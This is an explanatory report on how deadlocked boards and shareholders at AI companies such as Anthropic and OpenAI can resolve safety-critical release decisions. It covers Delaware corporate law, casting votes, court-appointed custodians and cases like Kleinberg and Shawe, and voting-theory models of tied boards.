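# Breaking Board and Shareholder Deadlock over Safety-Critical Decisions at AI Companies

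## What deadlock means in a company, and the ways it can be broken

In company law, deadlock occurs when the body entitled to decide cannot reach the vote it needs and no one else can readily decide for it. The term usually comes up in discussions of boards of directors. Jason Donaldson, Nadya Malenko and Giorgia Piacentino, three finance researchers writing for ECGI, a research network on corporate governance, cite a 2014 survey in which 67 percent of directors said their boards had been unable to decide some issues, and 37 percent said they had faced a dispute that threatened the company's survival. Their example is Uber, whose eight directors struggled in 2017 to agree on a chief executive. Meg Whitman, a front-runner for the job, withdrew because she found the board "still too fractured".

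Uber's stall hurt mainly Uber, but a stall at a company that builds advanced AI may endanger people who have no connection with the company. Here, a safety-critical decision means a decision to train, release, restrict, pause or withdraw an AI system where a mistake could cause severe harm outside the company. If the directors cannot agree on such a decision, whoever ends the stall briefly has more power than any of them, so it matters who that person is, how quickly they can act, and who can dismiss them.

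### Who decides what in a Delaware company

Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* states that the company, which develops the Claude models, is a Delaware corporation, like most large American companies. Delaware law therefore sets the default rules. A company can change many of them in its certificate of incorporation (the charter, which it files with the state) or its bylaws (its internal rules).

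Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board manages the company's business or directs those who do, unless the charter gives that power to someone else. Officers, such as the chief executive, run the business from day to day and carry out policies that the board has "supposedly" fixed (*Functions And Powers Of Directors*). Shareholders elect the directors and vote on a few major acts, such as mergers, voluntary dissolution and the sale of substantially all the company's assets. Releasing an AI model is not one of those acts, so a shareholder who wants a model held back must normally try to achieve this through the election of directors.

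A board can act only when a quorum of directors attends, which by default is a majority of all seats, including empty ones. A motion then passes if a majority of the directors present vote for it, unless the charter or bylaws require a larger share (a supermajority). The charter may also give some directors more votes than others. This makes it lawful in Delaware to give one director a casting vote, which is an extra vote used only to break a tie.

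Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, most shareholder resolutions need a majority of the shares present, but a candidate for director needs only a plurality, meaning more votes than any rival. Many companies also issue several classes of shares with different rights. In a class vote, the holders of one class vote separately, and the other shareholders cannot outvote them. The Delaware Code gives a class such a vote on any charter amendment that would adversely change its powers, preferences or special rights. Where the charter lets a class elect a director, only that class can remove the director without cause. Anthropic has built on this last rule. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a single special share allows the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees, to elect and remove a majority of the board.

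Directors also owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act carefully and loyally for the company and its shareholders rather than for themselves. Directors of an ordinary corporation must seek to maximise its long-term value for shareholders and may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end, according to the summary of case law in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026). A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those whom the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, turned its commercial operations into one in October 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*).

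This balancing duty does not determine what a divided board should do. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a director meets the duty by making an informed and disinterested decision, unless it is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". If three directors vote to release a model and three vote to hold it, they can all pass that test.

The courts apply it generously. Greco and Guarnera describe a July 2026 ruling about MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that was running short of cash. A committee of its directors had approved a rescue that let two lenders raise their stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. Other shareholders sued, but they conceded that the committee was independent and complained only about how well it had served their financial interests. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes, dismissed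 the claims.

People outside the company cannot enforce the public benefit provisions against a director. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests, and they must hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported a $1.5 trillion valuation before Anthropic's listing, which would make 2 percent worth $30 billion. The listing therefore made many more shareholders eligible to sue. But although a lawsuit can challenge a decision, it does not give a split board the vote it needs to make one.

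### Four ways for a decision to stall

The simplest deadlock is a tied vote, as when six directors split three to three on whether to release a model. The motion fails because a majority of six is four. A board with an odd number of seats can also tie if a seat is vacant. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the forum user loops (2026) counted six directors in Anthropic's seven seats on 7 October 2026. One director had resigned in May, and the trust had not yet replaced him. A tie on that board would not be a deadlock, because the charter gives the chief executive a casting vote. People who hold shares jointly can also tie. If voting trustees split evenly and their agreement does not cover ties, Delaware law divides the vote equally among them, which may carry the tie into the shareholders' meeting.

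A proposal can also fail with more votes for it than against it, because it falls short of a supermajority or because someone has a veto. Earlier versions of Anthropic's charter, according to loops, required certain decisions to have the approval of either 61 percent of the directors or the one director elected by certain investors. On a full board of seven, 61 percent means five directors, so a majority of four without the investors' director would have lost. Supermajority rules can also block shareholder decisions. Vice Chancellor Fioravanti of the Court of Chancery heard a case about a company that wanted to move its legal home to Nevada. The statute required a majority of the outstanding votes, and the chief executive alone controlled about 49 percent, so approval under that standard was almost certain. But the company's charter required a two-thirds vote for amendments. Where such a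 rule applies, holders of just over a third of the votes can block the other shareholders.

Sometimes a board has too few directors in office to vote. The Delaware Court of Chancery considered such a case in *Applied Energetics v. Farley*. Farley was the only director left on a three-seat board when he issued himself 25 million shares and gave himself a salary of $150,000 a year. The quorum was two, so he could not validly do either. A sole remaining director can ordinarily fill the empty seats, and this is often the quickest way to break the deadlock. But where a class of shares elects its own directors, by default only the remaining directors of that class can fill its vacancies.

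In the last situation, the board validly makes a decision but cannot carry it out. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), nearly 670 of some 700 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. He returned within five days, under a new board.

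Lawyers would not call this episode deadlock, because the board had the votes it needed. The Delaware statute on court-appointed custodians, for example, concerns directors too divided to obtain the required vote. The episode is still relevant because breaking a tie produces a decision but doesn't guarantee that others will accept it. A trustee or judge's appointee who settled a split board in favour of withholding a model would still face the same employees and investors. It is uncertain how far the parallel goes, because an independent review, as Stokel-Walker notes, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about AI safety.

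### What happens if nobody decides

When a motion fails, the model is subject to the default outcome, which is whatever happens if no one makes a decision. That default depends on how the company's rules frame the question.

Suppose the same six directors split three to three on whether to release a model, and a motion needs four votes to pass. If the rules require the board's approval before a release, the motion to release fails and the model waits. If management may release a model unless the board objects, the motion to stop the release fails and the model ships. The directors' views are the same in both cases, so the person who drafted the rule has in effect decided the matter, perhaps years earlier and without this model in mind.

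OpenAI's published arrangements look closer to a rule that models are released unless someone objects. Stokel-Walker reports that the chief executive, or someone designated in his place, ultimately decides whether a model is safe enough to release, while a Safety and Security Committee within the controlling non-profit can halt the release. If that committee split evenly, the chief executive's decision would presumably stand. Anthropic's arrangements are less clear, and Stokel-Walker could not establish from its prospectus (a disclosure document for investors) who has the final say over releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told him he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board.

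The effect of a deadlock also depends on whether the model has been released. A rule that nothing happens without a majority favours caution before release, but afterwards it keeps the model in public use while the directors argue over withdrawing it. A company that wanted a tied board always to err towards caution would need a tied vote to block a release but trigger a withdrawal.

### The families of remedy

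Some remedies must be set up in advance in the charter or a contract, while others are available under general law. In the table, a custodian is someone a Delaware court appoints to run a corporation, or to vote on its board, during a deadlock. A provisional director is a neutral extra director a court appoints to make a majority possible.

| Remedy | Who decides | What triggers it | Who can remove that person |
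|---|---|---|---|
| Extra vote inside the board | The director who holds the vote, such as the chief executive | A tied vote | Those who elect that director; if the vote belongs to an office, also those who fill the office |
| Replacement of directors by shareholders or a trust | The new directors | A vote by the holders of the relevant shares | The same shareholders or trust |
| Outside expert | The expert, if the charter or a contract makes the opinion binding; otherwise still the board | An event that the charter or contract specifies | Whoever the charter or contract names |
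| Court appointee | A custodian or provisional director | An application, usually by a shareholder, and a judge's finding of deadlock | The court |
| State-held right | A government or one of its agencies | A proposed act that the right covers | The government, under public law |

A casting vote is the fastest of these methods because it breaks the tie in the same meeting. Its weakness is that the holder has usually taken a side already. If a chief executive who holds the casting vote wants to release a model, and three of six directors agree, counting the chief executive, the chief executive can approve the release without a second opinion.

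Shareholders can also hold tie-breaking votes. In September 2026, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* reported that the company planned a special class of stock for employees to break ties on some corporate issues. This stock would probably be of little use on general matters, where the co-founders' special share would carry 50.1 percent of the vote.

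Replacing directors takes longer if it requires a meeting, because Delaware law requires between 10 and 60 days' notice to shareholders. Unless the charter forbids it, however, holders with enough votes can act by written consent without a meeting, so a trust that owns all the shares in a class could in principle act as soon as its trustees agreed. The new directors would still have to make the decision themselves. The power to replace directors also doesn't extend directly to executives. Anthropic's trust cannot dismiss the chief executive under the powers in the prospectus, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out.

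A deadlocked board can easily consult outside experts, but it doesn't have to follow their advice. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on a competent adviser whom the company has chosen with reasonable care. That protection may persuade a wavering director to change sides, but the expert has no vote to break the tie. An expert's opinion would bind the board only if the company had arranged this beforehand, most securely in its charter, which can assign the board's powers to other people.

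A court appointee is attractive because they owe the position to neither faction, but someone with standing has to sue to get one appointed. State-held rights have the least precedent at AI companies. OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's attorney general in 2025, but as Stokel-Walker describes it, the terms secure powers for OpenAI's own foundation and safety committee rather than a vote for the state.

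### How good the evidence is

Most of the evidence on these devices comes from company law, in public statutes and judgments. The Delaware disputes above concerned a salary, a rescue loan and a change of legal home, and judges in such cases had no reason to consider how a deadlocked board might affect the public. Few cases involve AI companies, and the best known, at OpenAI in 2023, was a dispute over the chief executive's job.

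Several of the most useful documents were still private shortly before Anthropic's listing. In October 2026 loops listed the trust agreement, the voting agreement and the investors' rights agreement as unpublished, but thought the first two might appear during the listing process. The charter alone did not show how shareholders could dissolve the trust, or whether the voting agreement bound the trustees in choosing directors. Outsiders have a similar difficulty with OpenAI. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" when the law requires it to publish so little.

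## What theory says about tied boards and tie-breaking votes

Boards rarely publish how their directors voted, so researchers who study deadlock rely mostly on surveys and mathematical models. The figures quoted earlier on how often directors fail to agree come from the *Conflicts in the Boardroom Survey* (2014). The International Finance Corporation (IFC), part of the World Bank Group, and a London mediation body questioned 191 board members around the world for the survey in late 2013. Most had met unresolved issues at some time, but only 15.6 percent said that disputes frequently went unresolved. The 37 percent quoted earlier for disputes that threatened a company's survival came from ECGI's summary and appears to be a mistake, because the survey itself gives 29.6 percent.

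The survey is a poor guide to how often votes tie. IFC counted unresolved issues of every kind, and 43 percent of respondents had served on boards for more than ten years, which gave them a long time to encounter one. Only 22.4 percent came from listed companies, the largest regional group came from Sub-Saharan Africa, and some were directors IFC had nominated. The survey is more useful on how disputes end. About 20 percent of respondents said that someone with authority inside the organisation frequently settled them, while only 3 percent said that courts or arbitrators frequently did.

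### Why directors may block a change they want

In *Deadlock on the Board*, Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino (2020) try to explain why a board might keep a chief executive even though every director thinks the available replacement is better. They call this deadlock, although it doesn't require a tied vote.

In the model, a board of at least three directors votes twice, each time between the policy in place (the current chief executive, for example) and one alternative. The alternative wins only if more than half the directors vote for it, so a tie keeps the current policy. Every policy has a value v between 0 and 1, which matters to all the directors and to the shareholders. Each director also has a favourite type of policy and gets an extra benefit b whenever a policy of that type is in place. Alternatives turn up at random, and q is the chance that the next one will be a given director's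 favourite type.

The researchers call a board diverse when no majority of directors shares a favourite type. On such a board, the better policy wins the second vote because there is no later vote to bargain over and most directors have no special attachment to either policy.

At the first vote, the directors know that this will happen. If they adopt a good policy now, it will be hard to beat later, even when a director's own favourite comes up. Take a director who has no special attachment to either of the policies on offer. If the first vote leaves a policy of value v in place, that director can expect a total payoff of

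v + δ[(1 + v²)/2 + (1 − v)qb]

where δ is the weight the director gives to the second period. The first v is what the policy yields now. The term (1 + v²)/2 is the expected value of whichever policy is better at the second vote. The last term is the chance that the next alternative beats the current policy and is also the director's favourite, multiplied by the benefit b. A higher v raises the first two terms but lowers the last one. If v₀ is the value of the current policy and v₁ that of a better alternative, the board keeps the worse policy when

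qb ≥ 1/δ + (v₀ + v₁)/2

Suppose there are three directors, with q = 1/3, b = 6 and δ = 1. A director's expected payoff is 2.32 from keeping a policy worth 0.2 and 2.08 from adopting one worth 0.6, so the director votes against the better policy. (The calculations in this and the later worked examples are this report's own.) Donaldson and colleagues quote a Bloomberg report of a similar suspicion at Uber in 2017. Some people argued that Travis Kalanick, a director and former chief executive, would prefer a weak successor because that would help him make a comeback.

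A casting vote would not help this board, because the directors vote the change down and there is no tie to break. Even if everyone knew which director would control the next decision, that might not help. The others could still keep a weak policy today so that their own favourites would look good to that director by comparison. The same incentive can lead a board to replace a good policy with a worse one, for example by appointing a weak interim chief executive.

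None of this happens unless the directors' biases are very large. In the model, q cannot exceed one divided by the number of directors. With six directors and δ = 1, the benefit b would have to be at least 8.4 to block the change in the example, which is more than eight times the gap between the worst and best possible policies. If the second period mattered ten times as much as the first, b would still have to be at least 3.

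### Tenure, diversity and appointments

The weight δ can represent how long directors expect to remain on the board. Directors who will soon leave have little reason to protect their future bargaining power, and in the three-director example no director blocks if δ is below 0.5. Donaldson and colleagues also find that deadlock is more likely over policies that last. Their model therefore seems to fit the choice of a chief executive or a company-wide safety policy better than the release of a single AI model, which a newer one may replace within months.

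Diversity in this model means opposed preferences, which may come from private interests or sincere differences of belief. On an aligned board, a majority favours the same type of policy. These directors know they will win later votes too, so they don't block good policies strategically, but they adopt their favourites even when the alternatives are better for shareholders. Shareholders do better with a diverse board when directors' biases are small and with an aligned one when they are large.

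In the model, shareholders can have a reason to let the existing board choose some directors instead of choosing them all themselves. Suppose three directors with different favourite policies expect two more to join. If one of the three picks both newcomers, that director gains a majority of three out of five. A director who expects this has less reason to block a good policy today, because they will be able to replace it later with their own favourite. By giving up some control over appointments, shareholders in effect promise not to block that later change, which can prevent deadlock now. The argument extends to a chief executive who sits on the board.

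This result depends on several assumptions. The private benefit b must be larger than the value of either policy on offer, and neither policy can be any director's favourite. The director with the deciding vote must have a large enough share of the appointment power. Finally, the shareholders' gain from a better policy now must outweigh the harm from a more biased board later. Even then, shareholders should hand over just enough power to end the blocking and divide it among a bare majority of the directors. On a board of six, four directors would share the power equally and the other two would have none.

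For a safety-critical decision, the model's main weakness is that v measures value to shareholders. Harm to outsiders counts only if it reduces that value, and a board united behind hasty releases would not be deadlocked in the model. The evidence for the model is also indirect. Donaldson and colleagues cite research linking diverse boards to corporate policies that change little, but they accept that other theories could explain the link. A direct test would need records of how individual directors voted. China requires companies to disclose dissent by independent directors, but most countries do not.

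### When the threat of deadlock is useful

Ljungqvist and Raff (2020) argue in *When Does Board Diversity Benefit Shareholders?* that deadlock can be worth keeping. In their model, a board of two directors chooses between two strategies, only one of which will succeed. Each director can put effort into investigating which one is right. If either investigation works, both directors learn the answer; otherwise they have only a weak signal. The directors favour opposite strategies for private reasons, but they also suffer a loss, such as damage to their reputation, if the board goes against the evidence. When they disagree, the board follows one of them at random.

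If the biases are of middling strength, the two directors will agree when the evidence is strong but not when they have only the weak signal. Since deadlock hurts them both, each investigates harder beforehand. Suppose success is worth 1, the weak signal is right 60 percent of the time, the reputational loss is 0.5 and the cost of effort is set at 1. Each director would then find the answer with probability 0.29 if the two are unbiased and 0.43 if they have opposing biases. The expected value of the company would be 0.80 with the unbiased board and 0.84 with the opposed one.

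Ljungqvist and Raff conclude that devices for resolving deadlock may be undesirable. Their result holds only if investigation takes few resources, other information is poor, and directors are reluctant enough to ignore evidence and can share their findings credibly. If they cannot share findings credibly, a board whose directors share the same bias does better.

The paper does not examine a casting vote, but its algebra extends to one. If the same director always won ties, that director would gain less from investigating, because they would get their preferred strategy even if they learned nothing, while the other director would gain more. The chief executive of an AI company probably has the best access to test results, so giving them the casting vote, as Anthropic's charter does, could reduce the incentive to investigate for the person best placed to do it.

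### What a casting vote adds

A much older theory treats voting as a way of pooling judgments. Under Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the chance that the majority is right grows with the number of voters. The theorem usually assumes an odd number of voters, but *More, better or different?* (2024) points out that it also works for even numbers if something like a fair coin toss settles ties.

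Suppose six directors must judge whether a model is safe to release, and each is independently right with probability 0.6. A majority will be right with probability 0.544 and wrong with probability 0.179. The board will tie with probability 0.276.

In a tie, three directors are right and three are wrong. If they are equally skilled, each is as likely to be right as wrong, so a casting vote held by one of them is no more accurate than a coin toss. The board has already counted that director's judgment once. The casting vote raises the chance of a correct decision to 0.683, exactly the same as for a board of five without one. An independent seventh person of the same skill would be right in 60 percent of ties and would raise the chance to 0.710, a worthwhile improvement of less than three percentage points.

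The casting vote looks better if the chief executive knows more than the other directors. If the chief executive is right 70 percent of the time and the other five directors are each right 60 percent of the time, the chief executive would be right in about 61 percent of ties. The figure is below 70 percent because a tie occurs only when the other five split three to two against the chief executive. An outsider who is right 60 percent of the time would break ties about as well.

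If the directors' accuracy is known, the best method is to give more weight to the votes of the more accurate directors, a rule that *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) analyses. In this example, giving the chief executive an ordinary casting vote works best when the chief executive's accuracy is between 60 and about 77 percent. Above 77 percent or so, the chief executive's side should also win when it is outvoted four to two. But a board is unlikely to have made enough release decisions to measure anyone's accuracy, and a director who is good at judging a model can still be swayed by a personal interest in releasing it.

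### When a tied board should pause

These calculations treat a harmful release and a needless delay as equally bad mistakes. They also leave out how likely danger was before the vote. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that simple majority voting makes the fewest errors when both answers are equally likely beforehand. In a release decision, they may not be.

Let p be the chance, before anyone votes, that releasing the model would cause severe harm. Let L be the cost of a harmful release and D the cost of a needless delay. Releasing the model has an expected cost of pL, and pausing has an expected cost of (1 − p)D. Pausing is therefore better when

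p > D/(L + D)

A tied vote doesn't change p, the estimated probability that a release would be harmful, because equally reliable votes on each side cancel out. If a harmful release would be 50 times as bad as a needless delay, the threshold for pausing is 1/51, or about 2 percent. A tied board that put the probability of harm above 2 percent before the vote should therefore pause, without needing a tie-breaking vote. Some proposed pause rules use this threshold.

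The same method applies to votes that are not tied. The table assumes a 10 percent chance, before the vote, that the model is dangerous, and that each director is right 60 percent of the time whether or not it is.

| Votes for and against release | Chance of danger after the vote | Better choice if L = 50D |
|---|---|---|
| 3–3 | 10% | Pause |
| 4–2 | 4.7% | Pause |
| 5–1 | 2.1% | Pause |
| 6–0 | 1.0% | Release |

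On these numbers, the board should release the model only if it is unanimous. A company that accepted these numbers would need to reconsider its ordinary majority rule as well as its rule for ties. It would also need to recalculate whenever new test results arrived or the board extended the pause, since both p and D could change.

### Where the arithmetic fails

Directors seldom judge independently, since they usually read the same reports and hear the same executives. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) write that real voters "notoriously" violate the assumption of independence. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) adds that independence and competence are in tension. A shared briefing may make every director better informed, but it also makes them more likely to be wrong together.

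This matters in a tie because the votes may not cancel out. Suppose three directors see danger after separate investigations, while the three who favour release all rely on one presentation from management. If the three votes for release count as a single piece of evidence, a 10 percent chance of danger rises to 20 percent.

Shared evidence also makes a seventh person less useful. Suppose that in half of all cases the evidence is clear and each reader is right 80 percent of the time, while in the other half it is misleading and each is right only 40 percent of the time. The average is still 60 percent, but most ties occur in the misleading cases. A seventh person who read the same evidence would be right in only 49 percent of ties. An outsider is therefore more useful if they can order new tests.

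The calculations also assume that directors vote for what they believe, and strategic voting violates this assumption. If a director opposes a pause to keep bargaining power for a later dispute, as in the model by Donaldson and colleagues, the vote provides no information about whether the AI model is safe.

Directors may also agree on how likely harm is but disagree about how bad it would be compared with a delay. Suppose all six put the chance of severe harm at 10 percent. Three think a harmful release would be 50 times as bad as a needless delay, so they vote to pause if the chance of harm is above about 2 percent. The other three think it would be only five times as bad, because they expect a less careful competitor to move first, which makes delay worse. They would pause only above about 17 percent, so they vote for release. More accurate forecasts of the danger would break this tie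 only if they moved the estimate below 2 percent or above 17 percent. Otherwise, whoever holds the deciding vote is choosing how much risk other people should bear.

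## Delaware court records: custodians and provisional directors

If a company has not settled in advance who casts the deciding vote, a Delaware judge may choose someone. Section 226 of the Delaware General Corporation Law lets the Court of Chancery appoint a custodian for a solvent company, or a receiver for an insolvent one. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Delaware Custodians* (2022) describes the section as a remedy for cases where the board or shareholders lack the "ability or willingness" to act.

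Any shareholder can ask the court for a custodian, even someone with one share in a listed AI company. A lawsuit over how the company's directors balanced profit against public benefit would require a much larger holding. Directors, employees and members of the public cannot apply unless they own shares. If the company is a charity without shares, the Delaware Code's *Appointment of custodian or receiver of corporation on deadlock* requires the applicant to send the state's attorney general a copy of the application within a week. That could matter in a dispute inside a non-profit that controls an AI company, although the attorney general receives only notice of the case and has no vote in it.

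### What an applicant must prove

One ground for appointing a custodian is that the shareholders are too divided to elect directors. Under section 226(a)(1), they must have met to hold an election and failed to replace directors whose terms had expired. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Giuricich v. Emtrol Corp.* (1982) explains how lawmakers relaxed this test in 1967. Before then, the shareholders had to be equally split and usually had to fail at two annual elections in a row. Now one failed election is enough, the split need not be equal, and the applicant does not have to prove harm to the company. The Delaware Court of Chancery held in *Bentas v. Haseotes* (2000) that it could appoint a custodian even if the shareholders were deadlocked over only some of the seats.

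Few listed companies are likely to meet this test. A plurality normally elects a director, so an election fails only if the vote is tied. A tie could happen more easily in a class of shares that a handful of people control.

A board split over releasing a model would more naturally fall under section 226(a)(2), which covers divided directors. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Kleinberg v. Aharon* (2017) sets out three conditions for appointing a custodian. The directors must be too divided to reach the required vote. The division must be harming the business or threatening it with irreparable injury. And the shareholders must be unable to end the division by voting. Even if an applicant proves all three, the judge can refuse to appoint a custodian.

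The court will also not recognise a deadlock that one side has manufactured by refusing to consider any issue. If a faction blocked all discussion of a model, its shareholder allies could not expect the court to appoint a custodian. Morris James' *Chancery Denies Motion Seeking Appointment of a Receiver* reports that the court refused to appoint a receiver in December 2022 because the applicant had not met the conditions for director deadlock.

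Under *Section 226* of the Delaware Code, a custodian can have all the powers of a receiver but must continue the business rather than wind it up, unless the court orders otherwise. The Delaware Supreme Court has read these powers as an upper limit. The judge decides which of them the custodian gets and for how long, and should interfere in the company only as far as fairness and justice require. As a result, courts have appointed very different kinds of custodian.

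### Giving an outsider the deciding vote

Emtrol, the company in the 1982 case, made equipment for controlling industrial air pollution. Two of its officers owned half the shares, and another company, Continental Boilerworks, controlled the other half. Continental had once held 80 percent, and it kept control of the board after the officers used options to raise their stake to 50 percent. In 1979 the board's majority added two seats and gave them to relatives of Continental's representatives, which left the officers outnumbered five to two. The shareholders could not elect anyone when they met on 8 April 1981, so the existing directors stayed in office.

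The trial judge refused to appoint a custodian because neither Emtrol nor the officers had suffered any apparent injury. The Supreme Court reversed on 30 July 1982 and ordered the appointment of a strictly impartial custodian with "a proven business and executive background". Whenever the directors were not unanimous, the custodian alone would decide the question, and that decision would bind the company.

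This is a much larger power than a casting vote. Emtrol's board was not tied, since five directors could outvote two, but the order let a single dissenting director move any question from the board to the custodian. At an AI company, a similar order would let one director refer a release to the custodian out of worry, or refer a pause that everyone else supported out of impatience.

The custodian in *Kleinberg* had to act through the board. The company, Applied Cleantech, had developed machines that recovered cellulose from sewage. Its shareholders had agreed on a board of six. In practice the founder and chief executive, Refael Aharon, could fill three of the seats, but he had filled only two. In July 2016 he began to fear that the other three directors would remove him, so he gave the empty seat to his brother-in-law. On 22 August the board split three to three on whether to sue a Canadian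 business partner.

Four of the shareholders sued on 2 September, and on 13 February 2017 the court decided to appoint a custodian who could vote as a seventh director. The custodian would also call and chair meetings, set the agenda, decide whether to hold a vote, and record the board's actions. Three directors and the custodian would make a quorum, so neither faction could stop business by staying away. Vice Chancellor Laster suggested that the new majority might raise money from new investors, who could then change the balance among the shareholders and end the deadlock permanently.

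With all seven directors present, a motion would need four votes, so the custodian would need the support of at least three other directors to pass a plan. Control of the agenda may matter almost as much as the vote. Aharon had refused to let the board discuss replacing him, and someone with the same control at an AI company could decide whether the directors discussed a worrying test result.

Aharon had instead proposed giving the president, presumably meaning himself, "double power" in a tie. The judge took this as an implicit admission that the board was deadlocked and did not adopt the proposal.

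Delaware law also provides for a provisional director, whose role is similar to that of Applied Cleantech's custodian but narrower. Under section 353, in the Delaware Code's *Close Corporations; Special Provisions*, a provisional director is an impartial person with the same rights and vote as an elected director but none of a custodian's wider powers. The test is easier to meet because the applicant needs to show only that the directors are too divided to act and that the company can no longer run its business to the advantage of the shareholders generally. Half the directors in office can apply, as can the holders of a third of the shares that elect directors or, if several classes elect directors, of two-thirds of one such class. The holders of a majority of the voting shares, or of two-thirds of the class that applied, can dismiss the provisional director without going back to court.

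These rules would suit a board split over a model, because the directors could apply to the court themselves. But section 353 covers only close corporations, whose charters must limit them to 30 or fewer registered shareholders, restrict the transfer of shares, and forbid public offerings. This excludes Anthropic, which is a listed company, and probably any AI developer that has given shares to many investors and employees. As *Kleinberg* shows, a judge can reach much the same result under section 226, but a shareholder must apply and meet the harder test.

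### When a judge orders a sale

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Shawe v. Elting* (2017) concerned TransPerfect, a profitable translation company with more than 3,500 employees. Its founders, Philip Shawe and Elizabeth Elting, were its only directors and joint chief executives. Elting held 50 of its 100 shares, Shawe held 49, and his mother held one, which he treated as his own. The bylaws provided for a third director, but the seat had been empty since at least 2007. The founders fought over hiring, pay, leases and acquisitions. Acquisitions usually supplied 16.5 to 20 percent of annual revenue, but the company had made none since 2013.

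Elting applied for a custodian on 23 May 2014. After a six-day trial, the judge appointed one to mediate between the founders, but the mediation failed. He rejected doing nothing because the damage would continue. He also rejected giving a custodian a tie-breaking vote, because both founders were relatively young and the custodian might have to stay for decades. On 13 August 2015 he decided that a custodian should sell the company, though he called a sale a last resort. The Supreme Court upheld his decision in February 2017.

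Justice Valihura dissented. She argued that Delaware statutes that allow someone to take shares from an unwilling owner do so expressly, and that section 226 does not. Nobody had found an earlier case in which a court used the section to order a sale over a shareholder's objection. The majority replied that the phrase "except when the Court shall otherwise order" gave the judge this power, and that people who buy shares in a Delaware company accept the risk of a forced sale. Cole Schotz's *Delaware Court Orders Sale of Solvent Company’s Stock Despite Shareholder Objections* reports that the decision prompted a proposal for new legislation. The statute still contains the phrase the majority relied on.

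The two judges differed on tie-breaking custodians mainly because they had different expectations of how long the job would last. A dispute over one AI model looks more like the one at Applied Cleantech, since a few votes might settle it. But if the directors disagreed about safety in general, they would probably split again over the next model, and a judge might worry, as the TransPerfect judge did, about having to supervise the company indefinitely.

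After a sale, the buyer would decide whether a model was safe, and the buyer might be less cautious than either faction. The Supreme Court's majority approved of selling TransPerfect as a whole because this would protect jobs and bring the shareholders the best return. It had no reason to consider whether the buyer might harm anyone else.

The threat of a sale could still push directors to compromise. Zuckerman Spaeder, a law firm, calls it an incentive for rational directors to avoid complete dysfunction, but adds that deadlocks "aren't always rational". TransPerfect's founders kept fighting for more than a year after Elting asked for a custodian to sell the company.

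### When shareholders can end the split themselves

Aerojet Rocketdyne, a listed company that made rocket engines, had eight directors. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Aerojet Rocketdyne Holdings, Inc* (2022), the company's chief executive, Eileen Drake, and its executive chairman, Warren Lichtenstein, fell out over Lockheed Martin's planned takeover and whether to prepare for the deal to fail. In January 2022 the board split evenly over which candidates the company should back in the next board election. Lichtenstein's investment firm, which held about 5 percent of the shares, proposed its own list. On 31 January he and three other directors stayed away from a special meeting, so it had no quorum. The next day the company issued a press release criticising him.

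Lichtenstein and his three allies sued, asking the court to declare that neither half of the board could speak for the company in the election and to keep the company neutral. Vice Chancellor Will granted a temporary order on 15 February and largely ruled for them on 16 June. She left the shareholders to choose between the factions. Selinger reports in *Aerojet Rocketdyne shareholders elect CEO slate to board* that Drake's side announced on 30 June that its candidates had won more than 75 percent of the votes cast.

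A custodian would have been hard to justify at Aerojet because the shareholders could elect a new board. The same would be true at any AI company where someone can replace the directors. At Anthropic, for example, a judge would probably find that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as a shareholder, could end a board split. *Kleinberg* quotes a legal treatise saying that director deadlocks that shareholders cannot cure arise "only rarely". Applied Cleantech had such a deadlock because the shareholders' agreement fixed the seats that each faction could fill.

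An applicant would have a better case if the trustees were also tied. The outcome is less clear if the trustees could replace the directors but chose not to. The statute requires shareholders to be "unable" to end the division. Two equal factions that refuse to compromise can meet that test, as TransPerfect's founders did, but a single holder that prefers to leave the board alone probably does not.

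An election also decides who sits on the board, and only indirectly what the board does. Aerojet's shareholders chose between two lists of candidates with different views on the company's strategy. Shareholders of an AI developer could likewise elect the side that promised the fastest releases, without having to consider the people a release might harm.

A board can sometimes break a deadlock among shareholders by issuing more shares. Taft's *Delaware Chancery Approves Deadlocked Board's Stock Issuance Designed to Dilute Shareholder Equity* (2022) describes a dispute at UIP Companies, a property investment firm with two equal owners. When one died, his widow, Marion Coster, inherited his half. After two failed elections, she applied for a custodian, and the board responded by approving a sale of new shares that would dilute her stake. The Court of Chancery upheld the sale in May 2022. This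 tactic would be of little use to an evenly split board, because the board must be able to pass a motion to issue the shares.

### Whether danger to the public counts as injury

Section 226(a)(2) refers to injury to "the business of the corporation". In *Shawe* and *Kleinberg*, the judges counted harm to a company's reputation, goodwill, customer relationships and employee morale, and *Kleinberg* added the threat of insolvency. Neither judge treated danger to outsiders alone as enough. A shareholder who feared that a model would cause severe harm would have to show how that harm would damage the company, for example through lawsuits or lost customers.

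In TransPerfect, the judge relied heavily on managers and other employees who described low morale and resignations. If safety researchers were leaving an AI company because its board was deadlocked, their departures might carry more weight in court than their analysis of the model.

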